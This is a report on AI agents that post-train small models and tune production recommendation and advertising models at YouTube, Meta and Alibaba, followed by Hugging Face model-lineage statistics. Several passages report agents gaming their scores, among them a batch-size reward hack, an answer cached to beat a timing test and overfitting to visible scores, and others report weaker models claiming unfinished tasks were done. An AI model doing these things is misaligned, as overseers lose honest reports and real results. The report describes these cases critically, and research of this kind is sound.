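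Part of DeepSeek's lead comes from distilling a larger language model, which it did in 10 of its 28 jobs. GLM-5.2 did this twice and the two GPT agents never did. The benchmark allows distillation from a model that runs locally. A sensible engineer might do the same, though Gao and colleagues point out that distillation lets an agent raise its score with a fairly simple strategy.

### Training an agent to train models

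RSI-Dojo is a set of 281 training tasks for teaching smaller models to do post-training. To make it, Gao and colleagues collected datasets from three years of papers at seven conferences and from InspectAI, a platform for evaluating language models. An agent worked out how to obtain each dataset and run its evaluation, which produced 315 working tasks. The researchers then dropped tasks with unreliable scores and those where a strong model did not beat a small base model by at least ten points.

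Frontier models attempted the tasks for up to five hours each. Gao and colleagues used these sessions as training data after removing those where the agent cheated, where the trained model did not improve, or where the agent had bad habits, such as trying one recipe after another without looking at any errors. Only 324 sessions remained, which they cut into 1,240 training examples.

They used these examples to fine-tune two open models. The larger was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which Du and colleagues had also used as the starting point for MLExpert. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1 to 30.0, about the same as GLM-5.2's. The score of the smaller model, which has 9 billion parameters, rose from 7.7 to 16.5.

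Fine-tuning made the larger model much better at finishing the job. Before fine-tuning, it completed at least one training run in 15 of the 28 jobs and improved the base model in 11. Afterwards, it completed a run in all 28 and improved the base model in 26. Qwen3.6 without fine-tuning also had trouble finishing the job in NextUnit-Bench. The right training might fix much of that problem too, although nobody has tested the RSI-Dojo model on machine data.

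Both filters seem to matter. The researchers tested this on a shorter version of the benchmark, with 12 jobs of five hours each. On this version, the base model scores 0 and the developer's version scores 100. The agent scored 53.3 when trained on sessions that passed both filters, 30.7 with only the filter for bad habits, and 26.1 with only the filter for improvement. The exact figures are noisy because there were only 12 jobs.

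The agent's weaknesses follow from its training data. Frontier models rarely improved a small model on difficult mathematics, so the filter removed most of those sessions, and the trained agent made no progress on AIME in the shorter test. The training data also contained no sessions that used distillation, the method that gave other agents their largest gains in creative writing.

The training tasks may also overlap with the test tasks. Gao and colleagues describe several filters for their tasks but none for similarity to PostTrainBench's seven targets, and some of those targets also run on InspectAI. If the training tasks included a target, the agent could have learned which data work for that target in particular. The improvement across all four base models doesn't rule this out, because the targets are the same for each model.

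### Choosing the data

In PostTrainBench, an agent can score higher through better data, better settings or more successful runs. *AutoDataBench* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2026) fixed the training procedure so that only the choice of data could affect the score. Seven frontier models each worked on three tasks, three times per task. They had up to 24 hours and 20 rounds of training, and saw a score after each round. The researchers also kept a hidden test for the model with the best visible score.

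In the tool-use task, the agent received about 40,000 function-calling examples that the researchers had secretly corrupted, for example with wrong arguments. It had to choose or repair up to 16,000 of them. In the retrieval task, it prepared data for a model that finds relevant documents, including misleading documents that the model should learn to reject. The third task used Talkie, a language model trained only on text from before 1931. The agent had to use Wikipedia summaries to write questions and answers that would teach Talkie facts from later decades. The hidden test checked whether Talkie still knew the older facts.

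| Task and test | Starting point | Expert's data | Agents' data, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, visible | 70.5 | 81.7 | 80.8–82.0 |
| Tool use, hidden | 55.2 | 60.2 | 57.3–59.4 |
| Retrieval, visible | 34.4 | 40.6 | 36.2–40.5 |
| Retrieval, hidden | 31.1 | 34.8 | 26.2–30.2 |
| New facts, visible | 39.1 | 48.4 | 48.4–60.6 |
| Old facts, hidden | 47.8 | 48.6 | 47.2–50.4 |

The starting point is a random selection of data for the first two tasks and the untrained Talkie for the third.

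On tool use, the agents nearly matched an expert selection made from uncorrupted data. On new facts, most beat the expert, but the expert used only keywords and rules. A person using a language model might have done better.

The retrieval results are worrying because every agent improved the visible score, but every agent's average on the hidden test was below that of randomly chosen data. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best visible average and the worst hidden average. The expert's data improved both scores, so the task did not force a trade-off between them. The agents probably fitted their data too closely to the five document collections they could see, which they could do without breaking any rules.

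This result matters to users of PostTrainBench, because its agents also work toward a visible score and it has no hidden test on other material. A model that fills in function calls well on one benchmark may do worse with a company's own functions. The tool-use results are encouraging on this point, since all the agents beat random selection on the hidden test.

Yuan and colleagues also asked two agents to predict each score before training. On retrieval, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted the visible score closely, with an average error of 0.64 points, but its strategies in the standard runs still failed on unfamiliar documents.

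### Specialists with general ancestors

Unlike GPT-6 Astra's regressions for milling cutters, each specialist in PostTrainBench is a modified copy of a general base model, and another general model did the modifying. With distillation, a third may have written the training answers. A family tree of published models would normally show the base model but could easily miss the other two. ("What counts and family trees of published models show" covers how common shared ancestry is.)

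Most of this fits the infrastructure reading, and an agent could rebuild a lost specialist in a day. For most of these tasks, the frontier model that trained the specialist could almost certainly do the work better itself, so the reason to have the specialist is that it is cheaper to run. The main support for the services reading is that the assignment is bounded, with one target and ten hours. RSI-Dojo also supports it, because fine-tuning the builder on post-training sessions makes the builder more specialised. An economy with many such builders would look more like Drexler's layer of services that make other services.

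Agents could supply small models cheaply. Opus 4.6 cost \$600 to \$750 in tokens, apparently for a full set of 28 jobs, and the processor cost up to \$30 per job, which makes roughly \$50 per trained model. At the invented prices used earlier, a \$50 model would pay for itself after about 5,000 calls if it were good enough to use. Many of these models weren't, and the \$50 excludes the cost of staff to check them.

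As in the Kaggle competitions, people chose the task and the test before the agent started, and here they had also trained the base model. The job ends when the agent submits its checkpoint. When a company that uses a small model to sort its technicians' repair notes buys new pumps, the notes will start to mention parts and faults that were not in the training data. The Talkie task comes closest to this situation, since the agent has to add new facts without erasing old ones, but it does so only once and from a fixed set of articles. None of the three studies tracked a trained model through months of use or required an agent to detect that the model had become out of date.

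## Agents that maintain recommendation and advertising models in production

Recommendation and advertising models stay in use for years, and engineers keep changing them. On a site like YouTube, a retrieval model selects candidate videos for each visitor and a ranking model orders them. Engineers update such models because audiences, catalogues and hardware change, and because at this scale even a 0.05% gain can be worth launching. In 2026, engineers at Google, Meta and Alibaba described agents that do part of this work on models that earn money.

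Engineers test a change to a recommendation or advertising model twice. In the offline test, they train the changed model on logged behaviour and measure how well it predicts records left out of training, which takes hours. In the online test, or A/B test, they give one random group of users the new model and another group the old one, and compare how the two groups behave. This takes days or weeks, and a bad model can lose money while the test runs. Many changes that improve offline results make no difference to users, so an agent that only maximises an offline score can fail to improve the product.

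### YouTube's fast and slow loops

Wang and colleagues built their system for the model that ranks videos on YouTube's watch page. They write the task as one search inside another:

$$\Phi^* = \arg\max_{\Phi} \mathcal{M}(\theta^*(\Phi)) \;\; \text{subject to} \;\; \mathcal{G}(\Phi) \le C, \qquad \theta^*(\Phi) = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{proxy}}(\mathcal{D}; \theta, \Phi).$$

$\Phi$ is everything the agents may change: the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights), the architecture, and the reward, which defines what the model learns to predict. As in the AutoML formula, the right-hand part is ordinary training of the weights $\theta$, here on the logged data $\mathcal{D}$, and the left-hand part chooses between the trained models. AutoML scores the models on validation data, while this formula uses $\mathcal{M}$, the business metrics from live users. Costs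 $\mathcal{G}$ must stay under a limit $C$.

Two agents share the work because live results are slow and expensive to collect. The offline agent runs every five minutes to propose changes, start training jobs or score the ones that have finished. The online agent runs once a day. It ranks all the candidates so far, trains the best few, tests them on live traffic, collects the results and shuts down experiments that have fallen out of the top group.

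Both agents work from a shared experiment journal, which lists every configuration tried, its offline score and any live results. The journal goes into the prompt each time. If one kind of change keeps scoring well offline but failing with users, the offline agent can see this and try other kinds.

Each prompt gives the language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, one speciality: optimizers, architectures or rewards. Wang and colleagues found that when they put the whole codebase in a single prompt, the model invented details once the prompt reached about 400,000 tokens. They also had to ask for a mixture of cautious and bold proposals, because otherwise the agent drifted into small changes, such as trying a learning rate of 0.1 and then 0.11. A typical proposal changes about ten lines of a thousand-line model definition.

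Prediction errors under two different rewards are not comparable. A model that predicts only clicks has a lower error than one that predicts clicks and satisfaction, because the task is easier. When the reward changes, the reward agent therefore uses a different offline score, which measures how well the model's predictions match a behaviour such as watching a video for a long time. The agent looks for ideas by querying user logs, for example to see whether people watch shared videos for longer.

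### Results on live traffic

Wang and colleagues report nine changes from two parts of the site, which they call surfaces. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Surface | Change | Site-wide metric | Surface metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch page | New optimizer (RMSprop) | +0.06% (0.03 to 0.09) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| Watch page | Training four times faster | −0.01% (−0.05 to 0.03) | +0.06% (−0.02 to 0.13) |
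| Watch page | Training twice as fast again | +0.01% (−0.03 to 0.05) | +0.09% (0.04 to 0.15) |
| Watch page | Gated architecture | +0.06% (0.02 to 0.11) | +0.14% (0.08 to 0.21) |
| Watch page | Refinement of the gate | −0.02% (−0.05 to 0.01) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| Watch page | New signal in the reward | +0.05% (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.17% (0.13 to 0.22) |
| Watch page | Retuned reward | +0.05% (0.01 to 0.08) | +0.21% (0.13 to 0.29) |
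| Another surface | New optimizer (FTRL) | +0.03% (0.01 to 0.05) | +0.16% (0.06 to 0.26) |
| Another surface | New architecture (Wide & Deep) | +0.08% (0.04 to 0.13) | +1.10% (0.98 to 1.22) |

Six of the nine changes clearly raised the site-wide metric, and eight raised the metric for their own surface. The two training changes were meant to save time, so an unchanged site-wide metric counts as success for them. Together they made training eight times faster.

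The paper does not name its metrics, so it is hard to judge how much the gains matter. A 0.06% rise could be in hours watched, daily visitors or something else, and viewers might value some of these more than others.

The largest gain, 1.10%, came from Wide & Deep, an established design that combines a linear model with a deep network. Engineers had probably given that surface less attention than the watch page, since a well-known design could still improve it, but Wang and colleagues do not describe the surface's history.

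They also compared the agents' changes with every manual launch on the surface over six months. On average, the agents' changes did better than 64% of the manual launches on the site-wide metric and 73% on the surface metric. This is good evidence that the changes were as valuable as ordinary engineering work, but weaker evidence that the agents are better engineers, because the comparison leaves out failed attempts on both sides. The agents also ran around 100 experiments a week, while engineers ran about one to ten. Some of the agents' gains came from areas people had rarely explored, such as the optimizer, which engineers had left alone because tuning it took too many resources.

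Engineers had spent several months trying and failing to retune the reward so that both metrics improved. The online agent found a suitable combination of four settings in two weeks, using only live results.

The language-model tokens cost about \$20,000 over six months, or around \$8 per experiment at 100 experiments a week. But training and testing each candidate costs the same whether an agent or a person proposed it, so a team that runs ten times as many experiments pays for ten times as much training. The cost of training and testing belongs in $B$ in the break-even calculation, and can easily be the largest part of it.

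### Bigger gains with less detail

*RecEvolve* (Pan, Rungta and colleagues, 2026) describes another Google system, which works on a retrieval model. One network in this model represents the user as a list of numbers, a second does the same for each item, and the model retrieves the items whose lists best match the user's. In the system, one agent proposes ideas, another criticises them, a third writes the code, and an orchestrator keeps the records and passes each agent what it needs.

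The system completed 41 experiments in about two days. It raised NDCG, a score that rises when the relevant items appear nearer the top, by 19.9%, from 0.4796 to 0.5751. The biggest single improvement came from making longer watches count for more in training. In a live test, the final model raised user satisfaction by 3.77%.

That figure is much harder to interpret than those in YouTube's table, although it looks far larger. Pan and colleagues don't report an interval, the length of the test or how they defined satisfaction. The definition matters because the same change could affect a survey score and a count of return visits by very different amounts. The result makes it likely that the new model was better, but not that this system is more effective than the one Wang and colleagues built.

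Pan and colleagues say more about how the agents went wrong. In a separate session, the system found that it could raise its scores by cutting the training batch from about 8,000 examples to 1,000. During training, the model has to pick each user's item out of all the items in the batch. A smaller batch contains fewer wrong answers, so the score rises even if the model is no better. The system did not catch this reward hacking, but a person noticed it and restored the earlier version.

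Other weaknesses wasted compute without making the result less reliable. In long sessions, the agents sometimes retested ideas that had already failed. When they had only short training runs, they chose extreme learning rates that gave quick gains. After the 40th idea, they ran out of substantial proposals and made small changes that all failed.

*EvoRec* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba, is the closest comparison from outside the two American companies. Its agents improved an advertising model over 50 rounds. In a seven-day test on a Southeast Asian shopping platform, with 20% of users in each group, the new model raised advertising revenue by 1.85% and the click rate by 1.02%. Both gains were statistically significant, but the paper again gives no confidence intervals. Every five rounds, one agent turned the record of past experiments into general advice. Following advice about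 training on harder examples produced the largest single offline gain, 2.31%. Removing the record lowered the final offline score by 3.5%.

### How Meta's agent waits for training to finish

In a March 2026 post on its engineering blog, Meta introduced its Ranking Engineer Agent, which works on the models that rank advertisements. Training one of these models takes hours or days, too long for a chat assistant to keep track of the work.

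The agent therefore hibernates while a training job runs. It starts the job, leaves a background program to wait for it to finish, and shuts down. When the job ends, the program wakes the agent, which reloads its saved state and continues with the results. The general model uses no tokens during the wait, and one investigation can run for weeks.

An engineer and the agent write a plan together before any training begins. The agent draws on a database of past experiments and on published research, estimates how much GPU time the plan will take, and asks the engineer to confirm. It then tests individual ideas in parallel, combines the promising ones, and uses the rest of the budget on the best combinations. If a job runs out of memory or its error grows uncontrollably, the agent consults a list of common failures and adjusts the plan without asking anyone. It pauses or stops when it reaches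 the budget limit.

A related system, KernelEvolve, speeds up finished models by rewriting their kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's operations on a particular chip. An engineer specifies the operation, the chip and the performance target, and the system generates and tests hundreds of versions. Meta reports that one advertising model handled over 60% more requests on the same processors. That would cut the processor time per request by about 38%, which lowers the narrow model's running cost $n$. Meta's engineers also use the records of these searches to train smaller specialised models that write kernels more cheaply.

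### Doubled accuracy and fivefold output

Two claims from Meta's March post have to carry a lot of weight, because it gives few other results.

Meta's post reports that the agent "doubled average model accuracy over baseline approaches" across six models. This plausibly means that the agent improved the models twice as much as the usual methods did, for example by reducing error by 1% in a period when engineers would normally reduce it by 0.5%. Doubling the share of correct predictions would be close to impossible for a mature system, since doubling any accuracy above 50% would give more than 100%. Meta does not define accuracy or the baseline, or say whether the result comes from logged data or live users, so nobody outside the company can tell how much better the six models became.

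The claim about output is clearer. Three engineers using the agent delivered proposals to improve eight models. Such work had previously taken two engineers per model, so three engineers did the work of sixteen, a ratio of 5.3. Early users also went from one proposal to five in the same amount of time.

These figures are counts of proposals, and the post does not report how many led to a launch or how much each improved its model. Early adopters may also be unusually keen or have unusually suitable models. The agent probably saves a lot of engineering time, but the evidence for a factor of five is a comparison with past practice that lacks dates, a matched group and a measure of quality.

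### A-MLE's five stages

Gao and colleagues at Meta published a fuller account in September 2026. Most of the people credited in the March post also appear on this paper, so the two reports are not independent. Their system, A-MLE, works across dozens of advertising models, each with its own data, features and objective. An engineer starts a session by naming a model, an objective and an amount of compute. One agent then goes through five stages:

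1. It reads the model's current settings and past experiments and proposes techniques to try.
2. It plans a sequence of experiments that fits the compute allowance.
3. It edits a separate copy of the code, tests it, runs a short trial and then starts the full training job.
4. It checks whether the results are statistically significant and whether any group of users or advertisements got worse.
5. It writes the outcome, including failures, to a shared record that later sessions on other models can use.

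An engineer reviews the work at each boundary and can approve it, ask for changes or stop. The session ends with a documented proposal or failure.

The published gains come from one experimental model, which Meta chose because it takes little compute to run. A single idea for enlarging the architecture reduced the model's prediction error by 0.44%, and several rounds of architecture changes reduced it by 0.58%. A later version, which combined ideas about architecture and training efficiency, reduced it by 2.56%. Gao and colleagues give these offline results without uncertainty intervals and report no live test. They say only that A-MLE did several times or "much" better than before on engineers' productivity and the acceptance of proposals.

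They describe five ways the agent fails. It sometimes calls functions that do not exist. Automatic checks catch this before training starts, but only after compute has been spent. It also mistakes a cluster fault for a model fault and gives up on a good idea, so the engineers added rules to help it tell them apart. A third failure is promoting a candidate after one lucky run, which is less common now that the run is repeated automatically.

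The fourth failure is specific to models in active use. While the agent is testing a change, another team may update the production model, and the new version may already include the same improvement or no longer benefit from it. Gao and colleagues call this baseline drift. The agent compares each result with the latest version of the model, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. The last failure occurs with weaker language models, which make up training job identifiers and report unfinished tasks as finished.

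### Why neglected models gain most

Gao and colleagues report that A-MLE's largest gains came on models that had received the least attention from senior engineers. They publish no figures for these models to support the claim, but there are good reasons to expect it to be true.

Suppose a small advertising model brings in \$5 million a year (all figures are invented). A technique that already works elsewhere would raise this by 0.5%, or \$25,000, but adapting it to the small model would take a senior engineer four weeks and cost \$32,000. The company would lose money in the first year, and the engineer could earn it far more by working on a large model. So nobody makes the change, and the small model falls further behind. If an agent did most of the work and the engineer only spent two days reviewing it, the labour would cost \$3,200. The change would then make money in the first year as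 long as training cost less than \$21,800.

Neglected models also have easier improvements left than models that experts have tuned for years, where most of the obvious changes are already in place. Tian and colleagues saw something similar in their recommender experiments, where by far the largest gains came on a newer algorithm that nobody had fully tuned. A large percentage gain on a minor model can still be worth less than a tiny one on the main model, which is another reason the missing figures are needed.

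The agent finds these improvements with the help of a shared record, a set of text files under version control with an entry for each technique and each model. A technique's entry lists the kinds of model it suits and the result of each past trial. For example, a new way of representing a user's recent clicks might have improved one model. When the agent starts a session on a second model with a similar structure, it finds the entry, sees that nobody has tried the technique there and proposes it, citing the earlier result. It then adds the new outcome to the entry. Gao and colleagues say that the agent's strongest results came from transferring techniques between models in this way. The agent did worse on models whose production version had recently changed, because its ideas fitted the old version.

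A controlled experiment suggests that notes from one research task can help language models with other tasks, but not always. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had seven models write down what they had learned from one task and then attempt others with and without the notes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score was 0.093 higher with the notes, on a scale from 0 to 1, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 0.017 lower. Claude Opus 4.7 spent six rounds on a caching trick from its notes that could not help with the new task.

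Gemini also followed advice in its own earlier notes to use a shortcut. In a task to speed up a calculation, it stored the answer during the warm-up and returned it during the timed test, which raised its score sharply without making the calculation faster. A record that spreads good techniques to dozens of advertising models could spread a shortcut like this just as efficiently, so it is important that engineers review changes to the record.

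### A month of experiments on search suggestions

Meta's most detailed figures are for a different product, the suggestions people see when they tap the search bar, before typing. In *MLE Agents*, Li, Liang and Raj (2026) improved the model that ranks these suggestions. In each round, Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ideas, selected seven and wrote the code for each. The system trained the seven versions in parallel, along with an unchanged copy of the current model to show how much results vary by chance.

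The choice of offline score mattered a great deal. An earlier version of the system had maximised a measure of how well the model predicted clicks. This rewarded the model for easy cases in which people were heading straight for a known page, and offline wins often failed to help users. The engineers replaced it with

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.3 \times \text{click error} + 0.7 \times \text{later-engagement error},$$

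because past experiments had shown that predicting what people did after the click was a better guide to live results.

Over 31 days, the agents tested 1,097 changes and kept 325. Not all of these are real improvements. A change had to beat the unchanged copy by 0.0005, a threshold based on the average difference between repeated runs of the same model. If the threshold equals that average and the noise is normally distributed, a change with no effect would pass about 21% of the time. Li, Liang and Raj treat the 325 as decisions made during a search rather than as discoveries. The total improvement is much less likely to be noise, since the score fell from 0.6611 to 0.6388, a drop of about 45 times the threshold.

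The two most valuable changes adjusted settings in the loss function, though the agents also added mechanisms from the research literature that the team had never tried. In a live test lasting more than a week, users made 0.23% more searches (±0.15 percentage points). The new model also made the suggestions appear more slowly. The score did not penalise this delay, so people had to decide whether the increase in searches justified it.

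The campaign used about 360,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed \$2 per GPU-hour, that would cost \$720,000, or 36 times YouTube's token bill for six months. The best model appeared well before the end, so some of this spending did not improve the result.

### Does the harness matter more than the model?

Gao and colleagues conclude that an agent's reliability depends less on the language model than on the harness around it, and expect this to hold as models improve. Their main evidence comes from a set of questions about the operation of one advertising model. A language model with no machine-learning tools answered 8% correctly, an agent with general tools but no knowledge of Meta's advertising systems answered 16%, and A-MLE answered 68%.

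This shows that access to the right tools and knowledge is necessary. That is unsurprising, because the questions concern Meta's private settings and infrastructure, which no outside model has seen. The result does not show which of two good harnesses to choose, or how much a better model would help.

Gao and colleagues also tested different language models in the same harness. The stronger models completed over 90% of multi-step tasks on average, and the rest could not operate the system at all. In open-ended work, results also depended on how each model responded to the prompt. Under a stressful, competitive prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.0 found the largest improvement of any configuration, while GPT-5 became more cautious and lost most of its gains.

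Li, Liang and Raj also credit the loop more than the language model, but they acknowledge that they cannot compare the two because they used a single language model throughout.

YouTube's engineers did compare them by having each version of their agent explore 70 ideas for the optimizer in each of six runs. The table shows the resulting error in standard deviations from the average, so lower is better.

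| Version of the agent | Error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, full sorted history | −0.84 | −1.70 to −0.01 |
| Same, without being told it is an expert | −0.52 | −1.43 to 0.38 |
| Same, with the history in order of date | 0.06 | −0.93 to 1.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (smaller), full sorted history | 0.85 | 0.66 to 1.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no history | 1.05 | 0.94 to 1.16 |

Removing the history lowered performance by 1.89 standard deviations, about as much as changing to the smaller model, which lowered it by 1.69. The intervals with and without the expert role in the prompt overlap almost completely, although Wang and colleagues also call that role critical.

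By contrast, Brilliantov and colleagues found in benchmark tests that strong models no longer needed elaborate search programs to win Kaggle medals. Li, Yang and colleagues gave three models the same 36 research tasks in three harnesses. Changing the harness did not shift any model's average best score by more than 0.035 or alter the models' ranking. A better-suited harness mainly made results more consistent between runs.

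*Beyond the Model* (2026) reports that the advantage of a full harness over a minimal one on software repairs fell from 9.6 percentage points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 4.1 with Claude 4 Sonnet. If that trend continues, Meta's expectation that the harness will stay decisive looks doubtful, at least for tasks like software repair.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimates, across many benchmarks, that the choice of model makes 5.2 times as much difference as the choice of harness, but its models range from the tiny GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6. Four of the stronger ones (Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4) are within 0.05 of each other, while the range for harnesses is roughly 0.08. A company choosing among those four might gain more from picking the right harness than the right model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites another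 software test in which six leading models differed by 4.9 points in the same harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 differed by 9.5 points between two harnesses.

Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides comparing different things. Benchmark studies usually compare harnesses that all work, on a machine with standard tools that language models know from their training. Meta compares an agent that can use the company's private systems with one that largely can't. In production, the harness also has to handle problems that benchmarks leave out. During the month of search experiments, 2,798 training attempts failed or needed a retry, mostly because of temporary infrastructure faults. The model under test can also change during an experiment, and the gains are so small that a careless comparison would miss them. A stronger language model doesn't repair a cluster or get permission to read a database,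 but once the infrastructure works and the agent has access, a company probably gains more from a better model than from more scaffolding.

### What the companies don't publish

All these results come from the companies that built the systems. Outsiders cannot repeat the tests because the data, the code and usually the names of the metrics are private. Google and Meta also sell or promote AI products, so they benefit from a reputation for capable agents.

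The published accounts are probably more favourable than a complete record would be, because a team whose agent produced nothing useful has little reason to write a paper, and a company has even less reason to describe a launch that lost money. The papers do include failed ideas, such as the two rounds at Alibaba that made the model clearly worse, but those failures happened offline. They include no case of an agent's model doing serious harm in a live test. This may be because the checks work, or because cases where they failed were not published.

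### Who sets the goal and who approves a launch

| System | Who sets the goal | Who approves a launch | What the agent may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Engineers choose the metrics and limits and supply the first idea | Engineers review the live results; the agent starts the live tests | Optimizer, architecture and reward |
| RecEvolve | Engineers supply the guiding instructions and can add ideas | Not stated | Architecture, loss function and training settings |
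| Ranking Engineer Agent | An engineer plans with the agent and confirms the budget | People give final approval | Advertising models' code only |
| A-MLE | An engineer names the model, objective and compute | Engineers, through the usual review | A separate copy of the code and settings |
| Search suggestions | Engineers design the score and redirect the search | Engineers review the final model and run the live test | The ranking model's code and settings |
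| EvoRec | The target is fixed before the run | Not stated | The model's code and the agents' own written advice |

YouTube's system has the most freedom. Its online agent can put a new model in front of real users without human approval, and its offline agent can rewrite the reward. The system cannot change the business metrics used to judge the new reward. Engineers also set limits, such as allowing one metric to rise by no more than 1%. These limits protect only what someone thought to measure, and the slower search suggestions at Meta show how easily a problem can be left out of the score.

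Mu and colleagues describe their system's operation as "human-free". This description applies to the 50 rounds of experiments. They do not say who decided to run the live test or whether the model stayed in use afterwards.

A-MLE's sessions are close to Drexler's automated research services, since each has a set objective, a compute allowance and a definite end. YouTube's loops run every day with no natural end, which is closer to a standing goal, though people still choose the objectives. In both cases a general language model works on the narrow models, doing work that Drexler expected many specialised tools to share. This supports the infrastructure reading on who builds the models and the services reading on who holds the goals.

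A-MLE also comes closest to being a single agent that maintains a whole collection of narrow models. Its shared record lets it apply what it learned on one model to the next, but an engineer must approve its work at every stage.

Most of this work improves models rather than repairing them, though repair would be a stronger sign that an agent had taken over an engineer's responsibility. A-MLE can retrain a model on the latest data when someone assigns the task, and YouTube's offline agent trains its candidates on each day's new data. But none of the six accounts describes an agent that noticed a live model getting worse, found the cause and fixed it. That skill would be more useful to the company with the motors and pumps than improving models.

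## What counts and family trees of published models show

Outsiders can count only published models, not the ones companies keep private, such as the ranking models at Meta and YouTube. Most studies use Hugging Face, the site from which HuggingGPT picked its specialists. The site had more than three million public models by the end of November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's autumn figures. A year earlier, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied the 1.86 million models then on the site and traced which were derived from others.

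### How the family trees work

Anyone who uploads a model can tag it with its task, licence, languages and parent model. Laufer and colleagues collected these tags for every public model and linked each parent to its children. A child can be a fine-tuned model, an adapter (a small set of added weights), a quantised copy (which stores the weights less precisely to save memory) or a merge of several models.

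One of the family trees starts from IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and has 147 members over five generations. The original has 18 children, five of them fine-tuned models and 13 quantised copies. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned models, have children of their own.

The whole dataset contains 191,072 fine-tuning links. Leaving merges aside, a model has at most one parent, so about 10% of the models have a recorded fine-tuning parent. About 21% of these fine-tuned models have a recorded grandparent, and 6% have a recorded great-grandparent. Most lineages are therefore short, though a few trees are nearly 40 generations deep.

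Some families are enormous. The fine-tuned models form 119,795,843 pairs of siblings, and each pair gives two models a sibling, so the average number of siblings per fine-tuned model is

$$\frac{2 \times 119{,}795{,}843}{191{,}072} \approx 1{,}254.$$

A few parents with thousands of children account for this high average. The image generator FLUX.1-dev had the most children, counting all kinds.

### Do the children specialise?

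Fine-tuned models usually list fewer languages in their tags than their parents do, and the change is mostly towards English alone. Parent and child have different task labels in 23% of cases, and 95% of these changes run in the same direction along a single ordering of tasks, from basic jobs such as filling in missing words, through translation and text generation, to classification and reinforcement learning. Models fine-tuned from the same parent also have more similar tags than a parent and its child do, which suggests that different developers tend to change the same things.

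We can't determine from the tags how many of the models are narrow, because uploaders supply the tags and nobody tested the models to confirm them. A model with only an English tag may still translate French, and "text generation" can describe a general chatbot or a model that only summarises repair notes.

Many derivatives are not narrow. A quantised copy of Granite, for example, does the same jobs as the original, perhaps slightly worse. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counts derivatives more strictly, leaving out copies in formats for running models locally and any model with five or fewer downloads.

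### How many models descend from a few base models

Alibaba's Qwen models are the most common ancestors. Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, lists 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's. The Qwen figure is 2.6 times Meta's, which puts Meta's at about 58,000. The three companies' models together would then have about 292,000 derivatives, or 10% to 15% of all public models, depending on whether the total at the time was closer to three million or two million. By November, Qwen had more than 170,000 derivatives, still under 6% of the models on Hugging Face.

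These totals depend heavily on what counts as a derivative. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* reports that Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's figure. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 when it included every model tagged Qwen.

Republished copies complicate the count further. The third-largest source of derivatives in the summer report was Unsloth, a community account that publishes other developers' models, many of them Qwen models, in forms ready to fine-tune. If someone fine-tunes Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model, a count based only on immediate parents will list the new model under Unsloth. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, avoid this in some of their analyses by following the chain back to the original model.

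Other related models have no recorded link to each other. Laufer and colleagues treat two sizes of Qwen1.5 as separate families because neither is recorded as a child of the other. A model distilled from another may also have no recorded link to it.

About nine in ten models in the dataset have no recorded fine-tuning parent. An unknown share of these are adapters or quantised copies, others were trained from scratch, and others are fine-tuned models whose owners left the tag blank. Models outside any family tree lack documentation far more often than those inside one, so blank tags are probably common. The recorded families fit the 2023 prediction that most specialised models would be modified copies of a few base models. They don't show that this is true of most published models, and they are even weaker evidence about private ones.

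### A few models get most of the downloads

Longpre and colleagues had access to Hugging Face's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. Of 1.88 million models, the 851,000 with at least 200 downloads accounted for 97.6% of all downloads.

Just 2,875 models received 49.6% of all downloads. Hugging Face's spring report gives the same percentage for the top 200 models, probably because it misread Longpre and colleagues, who selected the top 200 for each of 265 weeks. Together, these lists contained 2,875 different models.

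Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, looked at the 3,000 most downloaded models in July 2026. The top ten had 24.8% of that group's downloads, and the top 100 had 53.4%.

A narrow model ranks first in each of these three rankings, although they cover different periods and follow different counting rules. The top model in Friedman's ranking is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings. The most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' ranking detects explicit images. The top entry in Longpre and colleagues' list is adetailer, a set of detectors that an add-on for image generators uses to find faces and hands.

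### Why uploads and downloads are poor measures of use

An invented example shows three ways these counts can mislead. The company with the motors and pumps fine-tunes a small language model to sort repair notes. Its engineer uploads the final version, four earlier versions and four quantised copies. The company downloads the final version once and runs it all year. The engineer also once uploaded a demonstration model, which another firm's automatic software test downloads every night without using its answers. Finally, the company has 20 private bearing detectors, one for each type of machine, which check 300 machines every hour.

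| Model | Public uploads | Downloads in a year | Useful runs in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair-note sorter | 9 | 1 | 50,000 |
| Demonstration model | 1 | 365 | 0 |
| 20 bearing detectors | 0 | 0 | 2,628,000 |

A count of uploads would show ten models, but the company uses 21, only one of which is public. The demonstration model has 365 times as many downloads as the sorter. Neither the upload count nor the download count includes the detectors, which do 98% of the useful work.

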